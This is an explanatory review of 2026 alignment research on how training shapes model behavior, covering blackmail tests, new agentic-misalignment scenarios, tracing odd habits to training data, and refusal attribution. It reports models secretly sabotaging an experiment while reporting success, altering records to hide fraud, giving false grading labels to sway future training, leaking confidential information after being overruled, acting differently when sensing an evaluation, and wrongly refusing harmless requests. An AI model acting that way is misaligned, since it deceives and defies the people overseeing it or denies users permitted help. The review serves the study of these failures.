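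If the training data was advice to users, the narrow rule doesn't cover the test. A model with the broad rule would pass all 20 runs with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82, and a model with the narrow rule with probability 0.78²⁰ ≈ 0.007. Passing favors the broad rule by about 118 to 1. If the training data resembled the test, both rules cover it and both models pass with probability 0.82, so the result favors neither. (The calculation treats the runs as independent. Twenty runs of one scenario tell us less than one run in each of 20 scenarios.)

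Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only released models that Anthropic trained on near-copies of the tests. Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone in the original scenario, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models in situations far from its training data. Those later models differ from Sonnet 4.5 in other ways, so the experiments on Sonnet 4 are a cleaner comparison.

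Sonnet 4.5's good score may also depend partly on recognizing the test. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model's blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7% when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in an evaluation. Suppressing them may also have disrupted something else, but the result is a reason to doubt that the 0% rate would hold outside an evaluation.

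The advice data was not wholly independent of the tests either. Anthropic first described the problem, a model willing to take extreme action for its own interests, and asked Claude for relevant principles. The team also tried many versions of its datasets while checking results on the same three tests. Choosing the version with the best score inflates that score, even if no training example resembles the test. The broader audit partly guards against this.

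### New failures in the summer of 2026

Anthropic has used these methods on every model it has released since Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original tests. Lynch and colleagues then looked for failures in other simulated workplaces, using an AI auditor to play the other characters, and found four kinds.

| What the model did | Clearest cases | Other results for Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Secretly altered an AI experiment it objected to | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 11 of 20 runs | No secret changes |
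| Changed company records to hide possible fraud | DeepSeek V4, 20 of 20; Grok 4.3, 19 of 20; GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6, 17 of 20 | Opus 4.6, 8 of 20; Opus 4.7, 3; Opus 4.5, 2; Opus 4.8, 1; Sonnet 4.6, none |
| Gave a false label when grading another model | Claude Mythos Preview, 86% of 90 attempts | Opus 4.7, 83%; Sonnet 4.6, 82%; Opus 4.8, 74%; Opus 4.6, 62% |
| Coached an employee to leak confidential information | Claude Opus 4.5 | No reliable count; Opus 4.7 tried to leak information itself in 3 of 20 runs |

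In the first scenario, Gemini replaced a file so that the experiment had no effect, then reported a successful run. Claude models sometimes interfered too, as Opus 4.6 did in 13 of 20 runs, but they told the research team. In the last scenario, Opus 4.5 believed that its company had published a misleading safety result. After managers told it to drop the matter and software blocked its email to outside auditors, it gave the evidence to a hesitant junior employee and helped her word a question for a channel shared with safety researchers at other labs.

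The grading experiment gives the strongest evidence about causes because Lynch and colleagues changed one thing at a time. The judge had to say whether another model had complied with an instruction. That model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct answer was always no. When told that answering no would train future models not to refuse, Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74% of the time, compared with 3% when the consequence was reversed. Some Claude judges gave false labels even when they could decline to answer, from 4% of attempts for Mythos Preview to 27% for Sonnet 4.6.

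A model trained to reason more about ethics might be more willing to mislead the people it works for when it disagrees with them. Nobody has tested this, so the origin of these failures is still unknown. The obvious test is to train one model with the advice data and one without it, and compare their labels.

The rates can't be used to rank the models, because Lynch and colleagues searched for failures, adjusted the scenarios while testing particular models, and chose grading transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend. Judges from four other companies gave false labels in 1 to 14% of attempts, but they might do worse on transcripts about other subjects. The study also doesn't compare models with and without the new safety training. It shows that a model can stop blackmailing people and still act against its users in other ways, so a zero on the blackmail test isn't enough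 to show that a model is safe in general.

### From an odd habit to a dataset

Murray and colleagues instead start from unwanted behavior and look for its source. They attribute the behavior to "chunky" post-training, in which developers combine separate datasets, each meant to teach one behavior. The model learns to associate each behavior with incidental features of its dataset, such as vocabulary or layout.

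Their search program, SURF, needs only the ability to send prompts to a model. The user describes a failure, such as refusing harmless requests. SURF then draws up to five features from a long list, for example "uses formal language", and has a language model write a prompt that combines them. A judge scores the target model's answer from 0 to 100 for how clearly it shows the failure. Features that appear in high-scoring prompts get more weight in the next round:

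weight of feature a = sum of the scores of the saved prompts that have feature a

Each search for wrongful refusals returned 75 prompts. All 75 produced a wrongful refusal in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4.1 mini, compared with 1% in Claude Opus 4.5. These figures measure how well the search worked, not how often users encounter wrongful refusals. Most failures persisted after rewording, typically occurring in tens of percent of answers. Adding Claude's published system prompts made them much less common.

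A second program, TURF, traces a failure to training data. A language model writes ten descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each answer. Given a failed answer, TURF picks out the descriptions that account for the failure and finds the 1,000 most similar descriptions of training answers. It then counts which features recur in the prompts paired with those answers. When Tülu 3 wrote unnecessary code, 831 of the 1,000 matches came from answers to prompts with very formal vocabulary. The formal word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in Tülu 3's training data, and 85% of those uses are in one coding dataset.

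The count alone is weak evidence because it isn't adjusted for how common a feature is in the training data. If most training prompts were formal, 831 matches would mean little. Establishing a cause still requires retraining, which has been done in one simple case. Tülu 3 tends to end two-part math solutions with "I hope it is correct", a phrase that occurs in 93% of such training examples. Models trained without the phrase never used it.

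The traced features predicted some new failures, as in the tests with LaTeX and restyled logic questions, but were less useful for predicting how strong a failure would be. Murray and colleagues traced all the behaviors to supervised fine-tuning, then measured several again after preference tuning and reinforcement learning. Some had become stronger and others weaker, and the team found no rule that predicted which. The behaviors were also present in versions of Tülu 3 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

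Tülu 3's habit of rejecting true claims about inventions weakened when other text came before the question, even when that text was ten more examples of the model pushing back. A failure that an analyst predicts for a single short question may therefore not occur in a long conversation.

Haiku 4.5, a commercial model, always answers "no" to "Is 2+5=7?" but never rejects "Would 2+5=7?". The team tested 60 versions of the question and found no clear pattern in what triggers the wrong answer. The explanation may lie in training data that Anthropic hasn't published.

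### Attributing a learned refusal rule

*Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, a June 2026 paper from the University of California, Santa Cruz, asks how each training example changes the rule by which a model decides to refuse. The team studied a Llama model with three billion parameters. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of features that each ideally stand for one kind of content, and kept 75 features that differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They then fitted a simple rule:

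predicted log p("I can't") = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₅x₇₅

Each x is the strength of a feature and each w is its weight. The weights have an exact formula,

W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀY

where X holds the features for every test prompt, Y holds the measured log-probabilities, and λ keeps the weights small. For each of 200 training pairs, the team simulated one training step and calculated how the weights would change.

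A weight can change because the model's log-probabilities change or because the feature's strengths change. In an invented case with one feature, two prompts and λ = 0, the feature has strengths 1 and 2, and the log-probabilities of refusal are −10 and −20, so the weight is (1 × −10 + 2 × −20) / (1² + 2²) = −10. If a training step raises the second log-probability to −15, the weight rises to −8 because the model is more likely to refuse. If the step instead raises the feature's second strength to 2.5, the weight rises to about −8.3, although the model is no more likely to refuse. Separating the two effects shows whether a training example changed the model's behavior or only its internal description of a prompt.

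The fitted rule describes the model poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, it predicted refusals with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. Its advantage over guessing was larger on a balanced set of harmful prompts, where it was 63.9% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The method would also miss any effect of an example on refusals that the 75 features don't capture.

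A feature for requests to characterize religious and ethnic groups had a large negative weight, which the team reads as a gap in the model's safety training. The better evidence for a gap is that the model refused only 32% of the 50 prompts that activated this feature most, compared with a baseline of 42.9%. The negative sign is weaker evidence because log-probabilities can't be positive, the features can't be negative, and the rule has no constant term, so some weights have to be negative for the sum to match the log-probabilities.

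The method's most useful finding is that training on refusals can have unintended effects. Training the model to refuse a story about murdering a warthog shifted the feature for violent scenes toward refusal, as one would hope. It also shifted features for ethnic stereotypes toward refusal and one for copyright questions toward compliance. Training it to refuse a crude question about anatomy mostly affected a feature for ordinary requests for information.

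To test whether this matters in practice, the team fine-tuned the model on all 200 pairs, then again without the pairs that seemed to teach the wrong lesson. One filter was automatic, and the other had people review the flagged pairs. The counts below follow from the published accuracy figures.

| Training | Harmful requests refused, of 100 | Harmless requests refused, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 74 | 4 |
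| All 200 pairs | 97 | 38 |
| Automatic filter | 96 | 36 |
| Filter with human review | 96 | 28 |

Human review raised accuracy by 4.5 percentage points over training on everything, mostly because the model refused fewer harmless requests. The model without fine-tuning was slightly more accurate overall. Refusals fell from 38 to 28 on only 100 harmless prompts, which could be chance, although a probability-based measure on 5,000 prompts pointed in the same direction. The team trained each version once and didn't try removing the same number of pairs at random. That control is essential because removing refusals of any kind would tend to make a model refuse less. The prompts used to choose the pairs also overlapped with those used to test the result, and no test covered a new kind of harm.

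### What outsiders can check

How much weight these studies can bear depends partly on who could have found a mistake in them.

| Study | Who ran it | What the tests kept separate from training | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The developer, on its own models | The blackmail-type scenarios, for the advice data and stories | Released models' behavior, but not the training data or experimental models |
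| Lynch and colleagues | Researchers from Theorem, Anthropic, MATS and the UK AI Security Institute | New scenarios, though the team adjusted them to find failures | All transcripts |
| Murray and colleagues | Researchers from the Anthropic Fellows Program, MATS, Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab | Math and logic questions altered to contain the traced features | Tülu 3's data and the SURF code |
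| *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* | University researchers | Little, because the prompt pools overlapped | An open model, code and data |

The most important claims for released assistants are the hardest to check. Anyone with access to Claude can test whether it blackmails people in the published scenarios, but only Anthropic can repeat the comparison between the advice and near-copy datasets on Claude Sonnet 4, and it says other developers may get different results. Anthropic did publish the temporary system prompts and many of the instructions it used to generate the data, so researchers could repeat the comparison on an open model such as OLMo. They could then measure how much individual examples influence blackmail, remove the most influential ones, retrain the models, and test them on scenarios written by people who had seen neither dataset.
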